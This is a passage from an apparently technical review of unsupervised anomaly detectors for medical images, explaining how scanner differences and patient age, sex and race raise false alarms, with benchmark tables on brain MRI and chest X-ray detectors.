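Noise is random variation from voxel to voxel. A reconstruction is usually smoother than the scan because the compressed code can't store most random detail, so most of the noise stays in the residual. Signal grows roughly in proportion to field strength, so a scan at 1.5 tesla has about twice as much noise relative to its signal as a scan at 3 tesla with otherwise identical settings.

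Doubling the noise can increase false alarms by far more than a factor of two. In a simple example, the noise follows a normal distribution, the reconstruction is perfectly smooth and the threshold is 0.10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, a healthy voxel exceeds the threshold only when its measured value is more than five standard deviations from its true value, which happens to fewer than one voxel in a million. If the standard deviation is 0.04, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations is enough, and the detector flags about 1.2% of healthy voxels.

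These voxels are scattered over the whole image, so a median filter, which replaces each voxel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removes most of them. The filter does not help a whole-scan score that averages the raw residuals. The average residual from Gaussian noise is about 0.8 times the noise's standard deviation, so it rises from 0.016 to 0.032 in this example. That increase of 0.016 is four times what the small lesion in the previous section's example adds to the average.

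Noise also makes very dark regions slightly brighter on average, because ordinary MRI images record only the strength of the signal, which cannot be negative. A noisier scanner can therefore produce residuals in dark fluid and, unless the developers have blanked it out, in the empty background around the head.

A change in resolution can leave residuals at edges. On a scan with thick slices, a voxel at the border of the brain may be half grey matter (intensity 0.50) and half fluid (0.10), which gives it an intensity of 0.30. A model trained on thinner slices tends to reconstruct the voxel as one tissue or the other, leaving a residual of 0.20 in a thin line along the border. If the new scan is instead sharper than the training scans, the model returns edges that are too soft, which also leaves a residual.

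Developers could remove the differences in sharpness by blurring or shrinking all scans, but this would also remove small lesions. Behrendt and colleagues cite an experiment in which enlarging the input from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256 pixels raised the Dice score for multiple sclerosis lesions by 145%. For brain tumours, which are much larger, 128 × 128 pixels worked better than 256 × 256.

### Uneven brightness, distortion and the rim of the brain

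MRI receiver coils pick up more signal from nearby tissue, and radio waves spread unevenly through the head, more so at higher field strengths. Both effects make the same tissue brighter in one part of the image than in another. If they multiply brightness by 0.9 on the left and 1.1 on the right, white matter that should have a brightness of 0.70 everywhere ranges from 0.63 to 0.77. The residual is 0.07 on both sides and fades to zero in the middle. Median filtering does not remove such broad, smooth patches because neighbouring voxels have similar residuals.

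Bias correction estimates this slow variation and divides it out, but not every dataset has been corrected. Frotscher and colleagues note that their collection includes both corrected and uncorrected scans.

Scanners also differ by manufacturer. Irregularities in the magnetic gradients that encode position bend the image slightly, mostly far from the centre, and each manufacturer corrects this with its own software. Frotscher and colleagues omitted this correction because it requires proprietary files from Siemens and many of their scans came from other machines. If a boundary between white and grey matter is then one voxel away from its position in the model's reconstruction, the residual along that boundary is about 0.20. Manufacturers' own smoothing and sharpening filters also alter edges. Because several things differ between manufacturers at once, a comparison of two makes cannot identify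 which difference raised the residuals.

Skull removal can produce the largest residuals. The software locates the border between the brain and its surroundings, and a change in contrast can shift that border. If a strip of bright fat is left behind, a model trained only on clean brains cannot reproduce it. If the cut is too deep, the scan has a brightness of 0 where the model restores grey matter at 0.50, so the residual is 0.50. Both errors appear around the rim, and leftover fat can also become the brightest voxel and rescale the entire scan. Frotscher and colleagues switched to different software when large lesions made their usual method unreliable. They also excluded one multiple sclerosis scan because skull removal had failed, but a hospital cannot simply exclude a patient.

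Excluding the edge of the brain reduces these alarms but leaves the tissue there unchecked. The guided diffusion detector removes three layers of two-millimetre voxels from the edge, or about six millimetres. The cortex is only about two to four millimetres thick, so the detector does not search much of the outer cortex.

### Why copying the scan prevents the alarm

All these examples assume that the model restores the values it learned from the training scans. Real models do this only partly, because they also take the new scan's appearance into account. If a model copies a share k of any deviation from the familiar values, the residual is

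residual = (1 − k) × deviation

With k = 0, the white matter from the brightness example has a residual of 0.14, and a lesion that deviates by 0.40 has a residual of 0.40. With k = 0.9, the residuals shrink to 0.014 and 0.04. At a threshold of 0.10, the model with k = 0.9 raises no false alarm on the new scanner, but it also misses the lesion. A low false positive rate therefore doesn't show that a detector is robust to scanner shift.

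*What do we learn?* (2022) shows that autoencoders trained on chest X-rays can also reconstruct images unlike any in their training data, such as a photograph of a celebrity. A model that had learned only what chests look like should have produced a chest instead. Such a detector could therefore return small residuals even if a hospital sent it entirely the wrong kind of image.

However, a model that reconstructs more accurately does not necessarily copy more lesions. In the guided diffusion study, a denoising autoencoder reconstructed healthy brains with a quarter of the error of a variational autoencoder (0.008 against 0.032). The study also divided each model's average error in diseased tissue by its average error in healthy tissue, so a higher ratio means better separation. The denoising autoencoder's ratio was higher on tumours (7.2 against 3.5) and on white matter hyperintensities,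 small spots that are common in older people (3.0 against 2.4), but slightly lower on multiple sclerosis (2.7 against 2.9).

A detector needs a high k for changes that affect the whole image and a low k for local ones. The guided diffusion model is designed to achieve this by passing a 128-number summary of the original scan to the network that removes the noise. The summary can hold coarse brightness but little detail. This approach relies on lesions being local. A disease that slightly changes the brightness of all the white matter would look like a change of scanner, and the model would copy it.

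### Eight detectors on familiar and unfamiliar scanners

The most extensive measurements come from the benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues. They trained separate detectors for T1- and T2-weighted images, using scans of healthy people from four collections. The reconstruction-based detectors were RIAD, IterMask, Disyre and ANDi. ANDi, which Frotscher developed, is a diffusion model that compares predicted and actual denoising steps at several noise levels and combines the differences. All four used much the same network, so that an older method would not perform worse merely because its original network was weaker.

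The feature-based detectors were PatchCore, FAE, UniAD and RD. FAE and UniAD reconstruct the features of a network trained on photographs. FAE compares the original and reconstructed features by local structure, while UniAD compares them by distance. RD is one of the student–teacher designs described earlier. The team invited each original method's lead author to review its version of their code.

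Each detector then needed a threshold. Many studies choose the one with the best Dice score on the test scans, which requires already knowing where the anomalies are. Frotscher and colleagues instead set aside 92 scans of patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and white matter hyperintensities, picked the threshold with the best average Dice score on those scans, and kept it fixed.

With the thresholds fixed, they ran the detectors on three groups of healthy people. Two came from the multi-site 1000 Functional Connectomes Project: 139 people scanned at 1.5 tesla in Munich, Oulu and Orangeburg, and 105 scanned at 3 tesla in Atlanta, Palo Alto and Ann Arbor. The third group, 92 people from the Transdiagnostic Connectome Project, had scans similar to the training data. Nobody in these groups was supposed to have a lesion, so every flagged voxel counts as a false positive. The table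 shows the per-voxel false positive rate on T1-weighted scans after median filtering.

| Detector | Type | Healthy, 1.5 tesla | Healthy, 3 tesla | Healthy, familiar scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIAD | reconstruction | 12.3% | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| IterMask | reconstruction | 16.0% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| ANDi | reconstruction | 0.48% | 0.58% | 0.38% |
| Disyre | reconstruction | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
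| FAE | feature | 1.44% | 1.23% | 0.22% |
| UniAD | feature | 1.12% | 1.01% | 0.66% |
| RD | feature | 7.95% | 3.16% | 1.29% |
| PatchCore | feature | 1.84% | 0.47% | 0.03% |

Every detector flagged more healthy tissue in both unfamiliar groups than in the familiar one, but the size of the increase varied widely. At 1.5 tesla, the rate was about 1.3 times the familiar group's for ANDi, 9 times for IterMask and 57 times for PatchCore. ANDi and Disyre flagged more at 3 tesla than at 1.5, so the lower field strength was not always worse.

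If a brain has a volume of 1.2 litres and the rate counts only brain voxels, IterMask's 16.0% is about 190 millilitres of healthy brain flagged as abnormal, compared with about 20 on the familiar scanner. Disyre's 0.08% is about 1 millilitre, or a thousand voxels of one cubic millimetre each. Frotscher and colleagues do not state which voxels the rate includes, but brain voxels are the more plausible reading. If the rate also counted the empty background in every slice, 16% would be more than 1.2 litres, the volume of the entire brain.

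### Why IterMask flagged so much

IterMask's design makes it vulnerable to a change of brightness scale. Its first network receives only the fine detail of the scan, essentially the edges, and predicts the rest of the image from that. The input lacks the overall brightness of each tissue, so the network fills it in from what it learned during training. In the formula above, k is close to 0 for brightness. This prevents the model from copying a lesion, but also from adapting to a new scanner.

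The later steps can add to the problem. IterMask keeps a voxel masked as long as its reconstruction error exceeds a limit set using healthy scans. If unfamiliar brightness pushes whole tissues over that limit, the mask may shrink very little. Disyre, by contrast, receives the image itself and learns to remove artificial lesions from it, so it can preserve the scan's general brightness.

The effect of the median filter supports this explanation, though Frotscher and colleagues did not test it directly. At 1.5 tesla the filter reduced ANDi's false positive rate from 3.7% to 0.48%, so most of ANDi's false positives must have been isolated specks. IterMask's rate fell only from 16.7% to 16.0%, as expected if its false positives filled large connected areas. PatchCore's also fell only slightly, from 2.1% to 1.8%, though its patch-based maps are coarse to begin with.

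The false positive rate also varied by sequence. On T2-weighted scans of the familiar group, IterMask flagged 0.02% of voxels, about one eightieth of its rate on T1-weighted scans of the same group. A rate measured on one sequence is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on another.

### How much of the increase is due to the scanner

The three groups consisted of different people, so the scanner may not explain the whole increase. Frotscher and colleagues attribute the differences to imaging protocols or demographics without separating the two, and the same benchmark links false positives to age and sex. They attribute the high rates at 1.5 tesla to the lower quality of those scans and their small number in the training set. For the 3-tesla group, they suspect scanners or protocols that were absent from training.

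Image processing is a less likely explanation, at least for the gap between the groups in the table, because Frotscher and colleagues prepared all three with the same procedure, including the same method of skull removal. That method may still have worked less well on images from some scanners than on others.

The Human Connectome Project's ageing study offers a rough check, with a fourth healthy group of 725 people scanned on one scanner. Their scans were processed in the same way as more than half of the training scans. IterMask flagged on average 0.49% of voxels in the men and 0.33% in the women, compared with 16.0% at 1.5 tesla. If unfamiliar people were the main cause of its false positives, it should have flagged far more voxels in a study of ageing. UniAD showed the reverse pattern, flagging 5.0% in the men and 3.2% in the women, compared with 1.1% at 1.5 tesla. Acquisition therefore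 seems to matter most for IterMask, while something about the people or the processing seems to matter more for UniAD.

Average rates also don't show how unevenly the false alarms are distributed across scans. In the ageing study, the standard deviation of IterMask's rate was larger than the mean for both sexes. Because the rate cannot go below zero, this means that a minority of people had far more flagged tissue than the rest. The mean of 16% at 1.5 tesla could likewise combine moderately affected scans with some on which the detector failed completely.

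Scanning the same healthy people on a scanner the detector was trained on and on a new one would isolate the scanner's effect, because their anatomy would be the same in both scans. Without such pairs, the table is best read as showing the combined effect of scanner and patient differences, which is also what a hospital would experience if it used a detector trained at another site.

### Stroke patients on known and unseen scanners

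The benchmark also includes a comparison that controls better for the patients' disease. It uses ATLAS, a collection of T1-weighted scans of stroke patients from many research groups. Frotscher and colleagues identified 262 scans from scanners that had also contributed training data and 227 from scanners that had not, while the origin of another 166 was unknown. Because large lesions are easier to outline than small ones, they sorted the patients into quarters by lesion volume and compared known with unseen scanners within each quarter.

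The Dice scores below pool all lesion sizes, so they are not yet corrected for size. The last column lists the quarters in which the two groups differed significantly after correction for testing all four.

| Detector | Dice, known scanners | Dice, unseen scanners | Quarters with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAD | 0.08 | 0.10 | none |
| IterMask | 0.11 | 0.09 | largest, smallest |
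| ANDi | 0.28 | 0.21 | largest |
| Disyre | 0.43 | 0.38 | largest, second largest |
| FAE | 0.18 | 0.17 | second largest, second smallest |
| UniAD | 0.18 | 0.18 | none |
| RD | 0.12 | 0.13 | none |
| PatchCore | 0.15 | 0.15 | none |

Three of the four reconstruction-based detectors performed differently on known and unseen scanners for the largest lesions, with very strong evidence for ANDi and Disyre (corrected p-values below one in a million). Three of the four feature-based detectors showed no significant difference in any quarter of the lesion sizes. FAE was the exception, and Frotscher and colleagues suspect this is because it compares features as if they were ordinary images, which makes it sensitive to the same things as a comparison of pixels.

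Frotscher and colleagues conclude that feature-based detectors are generally more robust to scanner differences. But UniAD, RD and PatchCore may appear robust only because their Dice scores were below 0.20 even on known scanners, which left little room for a drop. Disyre's score fell by 0.05, yet it still outlined strokes on unseen scanners better than any other detector did on known ones. The team also suggests that large lesions make models rely more on scanner-specific features of the image, but scores for small lesions may have been too low to fall much further.

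A stable Dice score is also a poor guide to false alarms in healthy people. PatchCore had the same Dice score on known and unseen scanners, yet its false positive rate in healthy people was more than fifty times as high at 1.5 tesla as on the familiar scanner. Differences between the scans may explain part of this, since the unseen scanners in ATLAS were not necessarily 1.5-tesla machines with poor image quality. But both results could occur even if the tests had used the same scanners, because Dice scores come only from patients with a lesion and combine hits with false positives.

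If a stroke covers 20,000 voxels and a detector flags 2,000 of them plus 3,000 healthy voxels on a known scanner, its Dice score is 2 × 2,000 / (5,000 + 20,000) = 0.16. An unseen scanner that raises all residuals might lead the detector to flag 4,000 lesion voxels and 26,000 healthy ones. The Dice score is then 2 × 4,000 / (30,000 + 20,000), which is still 0.16, even though the detector flags more than eight times as much healthy tissue. In a healthy person, who has no lesion to detect, the extra flagged voxels are all false positives.

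### Scanner effects outside brain MRI

All the measurements in this section come from brain MRI, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to other kinds of scan. The review by Mahé and colleagues does not fill this gap because it covers only structural brain imaging (MRI and some CT). It deliberately excludes PET, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, although researchers have applied generative models to PET scans of people with Alzheimer's disease.

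Judging from the physics, parts of this mechanism probably also apply outside MRI. CT has a calibrated brightness scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, so arbitrary scaling is largely not a problem as long as developers keep those units. Noise and sharpness still depend on the radiation dose and on the software that computes the image. PET scanners with lower resolution blur small areas of high uptake into their surroundings, so the same spot looks weaker, and a model that restores the strength it learned in training leaves a residual there. In chest X-rays, the manufacturer's processing changes contrast and sharpens edges, much as sequence settings and filters do in MRI.

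Retinal photographs vary with the camera, the lighting and the focus. In the study by Koch and colleagues described earlier, a shift towards low-quality retinal photographs was easy to recognise in batches of 500. This shows that the images differ measurably, but not how many healthy eyes a reconstruction-based detector would flag as a result. Measuring that requires running the detector, with its threshold fixed, on photographs of healthy eyes taken with another camera, as Frotscher and colleagues did with brain scanners.

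## How age, sex and race affect false alarms

Two healthy people scanned on the same machine with the same settings can get different anomaly scores because their anatomy differs. If a person's anatomy is rare among the training scans, the model reproduces it less well and the detector flags more of it. Most of the direct evidence comes from one brain MRI benchmark and one set of chest X-ray experiments. Both showed clear effects of age and sex, but men had more false alarms in the brain scans and women had more in the chest X-rays.

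### How much healthy anatomy varies

The ventricles show the effect of age on the brain most clearly. In the norm curves of *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life*, they are small at 18, grow slowly until about 50 and then enlarge rapidly. For *Characterization of Brain Volume Changes in Aging Individuals With Normal Cognition*, Fujita, Mori and colleagues (2023) followed 653 adults without dementia in Tokyo for over a decade, scanning them at each annual check-up. The ventricles grew by 1.0% a year in people in their forties and 2.5% in people in their eighties, while the whole brain shrank by 0.3% to 0.5% a year. At the overall average of 1.8% a year, forty years of growth add up to roughly 70% of the average ventricle volume.

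Brain volumes also varied more in the older groups, so a model needs more examples to learn the normal range at 80 than at 40.

Sex differences are less settled. *Topographic volume-standardization atlas of the human brain* cites reports that female brains are about 10% smaller than male ones. Correcting for brain size removes much of the variation between people in most structures, but not in the ventricles. A review, *Brain Morphometry and Cognitive Performance in Normal Brain Aging*, describes a study in which ventricles were 90% larger in the oldest men than in middle-aged men, compared with 60% for women. Other researchers cited in the review measured ventricle width and found no sex difference.

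Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, which makes chest X-rays differ between the sexes. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, point out that brain scans differ less, especially once software has aligned the brains to a common atlas. But the rigid alignment that Frotscher and colleagues used leaves differences in size, because it turns and shifts a brain without rescaling it.

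### Why the model gets rare anatomy wrong

A model trained mostly on young brains tends to reconstruct ventricles as narrow. In the T1-weighted scans from the earlier brightness example, fluid has a brightness of 0.15 and white matter 0.70. Where an older person's ventricle extends past the reconstructed edge, the scan shows fluid and the reconstruction shows white matter. The residual there is 0.55, about four times the 0.14 that a change of brightness scale left in white matter. If the person's ventricles hold 50 millilitres and the model reconstructs only 30, the detector flags 20 millilitres of normal fluid, or 1.7% of a 1.2-litre brain. A median filter removes little of this fluid because it forms a connected area.

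The model makes this mistake because training minimises the average error over all training scans. Suppose 98% of the scans come from group A and 2% from group B:

average error = 0.98 × error(A) + 0.02 × error(B)

Reducing the error in group A by 0.001 improves the average as much as reducing it in group B by 0.049. So if the model cannot reproduce both groups equally well, training favours A. A larger model might have enough capacity for both, but it would still have only a few examples of what is normal in B.

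### Brain MRI: more false positives in older people and in men

Frotscher and colleagues measured the effect in the 725 healthy participants of the Human Connectome Project's ageing study. That study scanned them all on the same model of scanner, though at several sites, so scanner model cannot explain differences within this group. Frotscher and colleagues applied the thresholds set earlier on patients with lesions.

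All eight detectors flagged more voxels in older people, on both T1- and T2-weighted scans. All eight also flagged more in men than in women. The table shows the per-voxel false positive rates on T1-weighted scans after median filtering.

| Detector | Men | Women | Men's rate relative to women's | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIAD | 14.1% | 12.5% | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| IterMask | 0.49% | 0.33% | 1.5 | 0.21 |
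| ANDi | 0.12% | 0.08% | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Disyre | 0.14% | 0.10% | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| FAE | 1.05% | 0.60% | 1.8 | 0.77 |
| UniAD | 4.95% | 3.16% | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| RD | 2.20% | 1.24% | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| PatchCore | 0.17% | 0.11% | 1.5 | 0.10 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the rates were normally distributed, FAE's value of 0.77 would mean that a random man has a higher rate than a random woman about 71% of the time, and PatchCore's 0.10 would mean 53%. On T2-weighted scans the differences were in the same direction but mostly smaller, and FAE's d fell to 0.25.

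Frotscher and colleagues note that the best detectors were among the least biased, which is true of the absolute amounts flagged but not of the ratios between the sexes. In a brain of 1.2 litres, Disyre flags about 0.4 millilitres more in the average man than in the average woman, and FAE about 5 millilitres more. But ANDi flags 50% more in men, while RIAD, a much worse detector, flags only 13% more. Disyre's d is small partly because its results varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of about 0.28% in both sexes, at least twice the average rate.

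Brain size might account for part of the sex difference. If the false-alarm rate were calculated over every voxel in the image, including the background, a brain 10% smaller would lower it by about 10% even if the detector flagged the same share of brain tissue. That would explain nearly all of RIAD's difference but only a small part of FAE's. The study also tested age and sex separately, so if the men were older than the women, some of the apparent sex effect would be due to age. Movement may contribute to the age effect, because older people often find it harder to lie still and movement blurs the scan.

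The training scans came from people aged 6 to 89, but 1,739 of the roughly 2,976 T1-weighted scans (58%) came from two collections of young people: a study of development in childhood and adolescence, and the young-adult collection that stops at age 35. The age range is therefore a poor guide to how many 75-year-olds were in the training data.

More scans in the same proportions would probably not have helped much. Frotscher and colleagues retrained all their detectors except RIAD on 92 scans, 3% of the original number. False positive rates on healthy people from a familiar scanner stayed about the same for all the retrained detectors except UniAD and IterMask. The experiment was not designed to test a different mix of ages.

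Many studies could not have revealed such effects because they did not test the model on a different population. In 11 of the 33 studies that Mahé and colleagues reviewed, the healthy training scans came from the same dataset as the diseased test scans.

### Chest X-rays: changing the training mix on purpose

The brain benchmark used the same mix of people for training throughout, so it cannot show whether a shortage of older people caused the false positives in that group. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) varied that mix in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, training 1,560 models on three public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda.

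The researchers compared men with women, young patients (up to 31) with old ones (61 and over), and, in MIMIC-CXR, Black patients with White patients. For each comparison, they varied one group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number fixed. All training images were labeled "no finding" or "normal". Half of the images in each test set showed disease, and the compared groups were equally represented, so a higher rate of disease in one group could not distort the result. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random starting points.

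Their main model, FAE, reconstructs features instead of pixels, and they checked the results with RD. The exact figures may therefore not apply to pixel-based detectors, although the brain benchmark found age and sex effects in those too.

### Why the ordinary AUROC hides the problem

Computing the AUROC separately for each group can miss differences in false alarms, because it compares a group's diseased patients only with healthy patients from the same group. If a group is rare in training, the model reconstructs both its healthy and its diseased images worse, so all of the group's anomaly scores rise. If their order doesn't change, the AUROC stays the same, but a hospital that applies one threshold to everybody will flag more healthy people from that group.

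Meissen and colleagues therefore defined a subgroup AUROC. For each threshold t, it takes the true positive rate (the share of diseased images flagged) from the whole population P, but the false positive rate from the healthy members of one group s:

TPR_P(t) = TP_P(t) / (TP_P(t) + FN_P(t))

FPR_s(t) = FP_s(t) / (FP_s(t) + TN_s(t))

sAUROC(s) = ∫₀¹ TPR_P( FPR_s⁻¹(x) ) dx

TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. FPR_s⁻¹(x) is the threshold at which the detector flags a share x of the healthy images from group s. The result is the chance that a random diseased image from any group scores higher than a random healthy image from group s.

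In this invented example, group B's scores are exactly 15 points higher than group A's:

| Group | Healthy scores | Diseased scores | Ordinary AUROC | Subgroup AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20 | 30, 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 25, 35 | 45, 55 | 1.00 | 0.875 |

Within each group, every diseased image scores higher than every healthy one, so the ordinary AUROC is perfect for both. But a healthy image from B scores 35, higher than a diseased image from A that scores 30. Pairing each diseased image from either group with each healthy image from B gives eight pairs, of which seven are in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.875. A shared threshold of 28 catches all four diseased images and flags none of the healthy people in A, but it flags half of those in B.

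On ChestX-ray14, too, a group's anomaly scores rose as its share of the training images fell. Its false positive rate also rose, at a threshold that caught 95% of all diseased images. But the ordinary AUROC stayed similar or got worse for every group when the share of men or of old patients increased.

Because the subgroup AUROC pools the diseased images from all groups, it cannot show whether a detector misses disease more often in one group than in another.

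### What happened when the shares changed

Each group's subgroup AUROC rose almost in a straight line with its share of the training images. The correlation was 0.98 in the experiments on sex and 0.97 in those on age. Meissen and colleagues call these relationships "fairness laws". In practice, a developer could train one model with none of the group and one with only that group, and then estimate the result for any share p in between:

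sAUROC at share p ≈ (1 − p) × sAUROC at 0% + p × sAUROC at 100%

These estimates were off by about 0.006 on average. Going from 0% to 100% raised the subgroup AUROC by about 0.089 for women and 0.050 for men, and by 0.074 for young patients and 0.040 for old ones. RD showed the same linear pattern.

Even when the training data was half men and half women, men had the higher subgroup AUROC in all three collections. On ChestX-ray14, it was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, so a random diseased X-ray got a higher anomaly score than a random healthy woman's X-ray only 60% of the time. Because the test set had as many healthy women as healthy men, a single AUROC for everyone would have been about 0.655 and would not have shown the gap.

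Judging by the average slopes, no training mix could easily close the gap. Moving from 50% to 100% women in the training set would raise the women's 0.60 by about 0.045 and lower the men's 0.71 by 0.025, which still leaves a gap of 0.04. On ChestX-ray14, Meissen and colleagues found the smallest gap when the training set contained no men. The gap was smallest with 70% women on CheXpert and with 80% on MIMIC-CXR.

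The effect of age was not consistent across datasets. With equal shares of young and old patients, results were better for old patients on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, but better for young patients on MIMIC-CXR (0.73 against 0.63).

Performance was worse still for patients who belonged to two disadvantaged groups. For this test, the team trained on normal images from MIMIC-CXR in roughly the proportions found at the hospital. Performance was better for men than for women, by 0.042 among the young and 0.085 among the old. It was also better for the young than for the old, by 0.112 among women and 0.068 among men. Old women were therefore about 0.15 below young men, a larger gap than the 0.11 (0.042 + 0.068) expected if the effects of age and sex simply added up.

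### The same detectors disadvantage men in one study and women in the other

FAE and RD appear in both studies. On brain MRI, both flag more healthy tissue in men, but on chest X-rays FAE gives healthy women worse scores than healthy men. Which sex has more false alarms must therefore depend at least partly on the images, the labels or the people in the datasets, rather than on the detector's design alone.

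The two studies also use different measures. Frotscher and colleagues counted flagged voxels in people presumed healthy, while Meissen and colleagues ranked whole X-rays of healthy people against those of sick people. A higher score for the whole image need not mean a larger flagged area, so we can compare the directions of the two sex differences but not their sizes.

### Too few examples, or harder anatomy?

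Petersen and colleagues offer a useful way to divide up the possible causes. They split a model's expected error in a group into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is how far the model's average prediction lies from the best possible one. Variance is how much the prediction depends on which patients were in the training set. More examples from a group can reduce bias and variance, but the irreducible error would remain even with unlimited data and an ideal model. The formula describes models that predict a diagnosis, but we can also ask whether a gap between groups in an anomaly detector would disappear with enough data or whether one group is harder to model.

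Under-representation clearly matters on chest X-rays, because the results changed when Meissen and colleagues changed only the mix of patients in the training data. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the results were still better for men when men and women were equally represented. The team suggests that some groups are harder for the model to represent.

Breast tissue is the obvious possible cause of false alarms on women's chest X-rays. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), its shadow can hide or mimic disease even for radiologists. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this idea with supervised classifiers. They removed the breasts by cropping the lower two fifths of every image, but the performance gap between the sexes remained.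 For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), classifiers did better on men in the NIH collection but better on women in CheXpert. When the team trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of which collection was used for training. They concluded that something about the datasets matters more than anatomy.

This is good evidence about classifiers, but it does not transfer easily to anomaly detectors. A pneumothorax classifier can learn to ignore the breasts, while an anomaly detector has to reproduce them, and every error there adds to the anomaly score. Weng and colleagues also found that the direction of the gap changed between datasets, whereas Meissen and colleagues found better performance for men in all three collections, as one would expect if anatomy were responsible. Running the cropping experiment with an anomaly detector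 would test that explanation directly.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) considers shortcut learning as another cause of gaps in classifiers. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the disease, such as a chest drain, which shows that a doctor has already treated a pneumothorax. A detector trained only on healthy images cannot learn such a link, and Meissen and colleagues excluded images with support devices, so shortcut learning is a less likely explanation for their results.

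In the brain, hard-to-model anatomy is a better explanation for the effect of age on false alarms than for the effect of sex. Older brains differ more from one another, so a training set with equal numbers of young and old people would still represent the old less completely. Nobody has an equally simple explanation for the higher rates in men. Larger heads and ventricles may contribute, but the findings on ventricles conflict, and Frotscher and colleagues did not correct the false positive rates for head or ventricle size.

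### Wrong labels and undiagnosed disease

An alarm is a false positive only if the person is healthy. In the chest X-ray collections, software assigned the label "no finding" based on radiologists' reports, and it made many mistakes. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) cites F1 scores for this label, comparing the software's labels with those of radiologists, of 54.3% on MIMIC-CXR and 76.9% on CheXpert. F1 uses the same formula as the Dice score. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) warns that such errors make differences between small groups especially hard to interpret.

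Wrong labels can make measured false positive rates differ between groups even when the detector is equally accurate for each. Suppose it flags 60% of diseased X-rays and 20% of healthy ones, regardless of the patient's age. If 5% of the young patients labelled "no finding" are actually ill, their measured false positive rate is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60%, or 22%. If 25% of the old patients with that label are ill, their measured rate is 30%.

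Label quality in MIMIC-CXR did not differ significantly between the sexes, so label errors are a poor explanation for the gap between men and women there. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* suggests that label errors could explain poor results in the oldest patients. That would fit the low score of 0.63 for old patients on MIMIC-CXR, but the better results for old patients in the other two collections would need a different explanation.

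Some of the voxels flagged in the brain scans of healthy 80-year-olds could also be real, undiagnosed abnormalities. Frotscher and colleagues assumed that lesions are extremely rare in their healthy volunteers, but white matter hyperintensities are common in older people. Fujita and colleagues note a growing consensus that neurodegenerative diseases begin decades before the first symptoms, and *Regional Brain Volume Variation Across Adulthood* describes telling normal ageing from the earliest signs of these diseases as a central challenge.

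This could explain part of the rise with age, but probably not all of it, because normal ageing also changes the brain a lot. A radiologist could tell whether some of the flagged regions are wide ventricles or actual lesions. Researchers would have to follow the volunteers for years to learn whose early shrinkage was due to illness.

### The evidence on race is thin

For detectors trained on healthy images, the direct evidence on race comes mainly from MIMIC-CXR, and it covers only Black and White patients because Meissen and colleagues found too few images of other groups. CheXpert would have left them about 500 training images, which was not enough. When Black and White patients had equal shares of the training data, FAE showed no significant difference between them. A group's share also correlated less strongly with its performance for race than for age or sex. The correlation averaged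 0.68 and was weakest for White patients (0.40). Frotscher and colleagues did not study ethnicity.

Comparing ordinary AUROCs can miss a race difference in false alarms, as a much larger study of supervised classifiers shows. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino patients using 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, the groups' ordinary AUROCs did not differ significantly for any model. But at the shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly for 107 models in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. The subgroup AUROC can reveal this kind of difference.

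Differences between hospitals can account for part of any such gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all hospitals, the median gap rose to 21 per 100. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so the pooled comparison also reflected everything else that differs between the two sites. The pattern persisted when the team pretrained the image-processing network on a race-balanced set, so a shortage of examples at this stage is unlikely to be the only cause, though the final classification step still learned from an unbalanced mix.

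For the brain, the closest evidence comes from normative models. These do not rebuild an image. They predict a measurement, such as the thickness of the cortex in one region, from a person's age and sex, and express how far the real value departs from the prediction:

z = (measured − predicted) / √(σ² + σ*²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and σ*² is the variance due to the model's uncertainty. A large z corresponds to a high anomaly score.

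Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, examined such models in 148 brain regions, using data from the Human Connectome Project and UK Biobank. A widely used model trained on about 58,000 people tended to predict a thicker cortex than Black and Asian participants had. In the Connectome data, the z-scores of Black and White participants differed significantly in 55% of regions. The team then trained new models on Connectome data that were 93% White and UK Biobank data that were 99.6% White. Adding race as an input reduced the share of regions that differed between Black and White participants from 51% to 5% in the Connectome data and from 37% to 7% in UK Biobank. A classifier could still infer race from the z-scores of all regions together, with average AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.77, respectively.

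A group's average can shift without producing many false alarms. Rutherford and colleagues also counted extreme values, with z above 2 or below −2. The pretrained model gave similar patterns of extreme values in all three groups in the Connectome data, but in UK Biobank, Asian participants had more than the other groups. *Population-level normative models reveal race- and socioeconomic-related variability in cortical thickness* found race-related differences of less than a fifth of a standard deviation in children. If z-scores are normally distributed, a shift of 0.2 raises the share beyond ±2 in a single region only from 4.6% to 5.0%. The effect on a score that averages many regions would be larger if they all shifted in the same direction.

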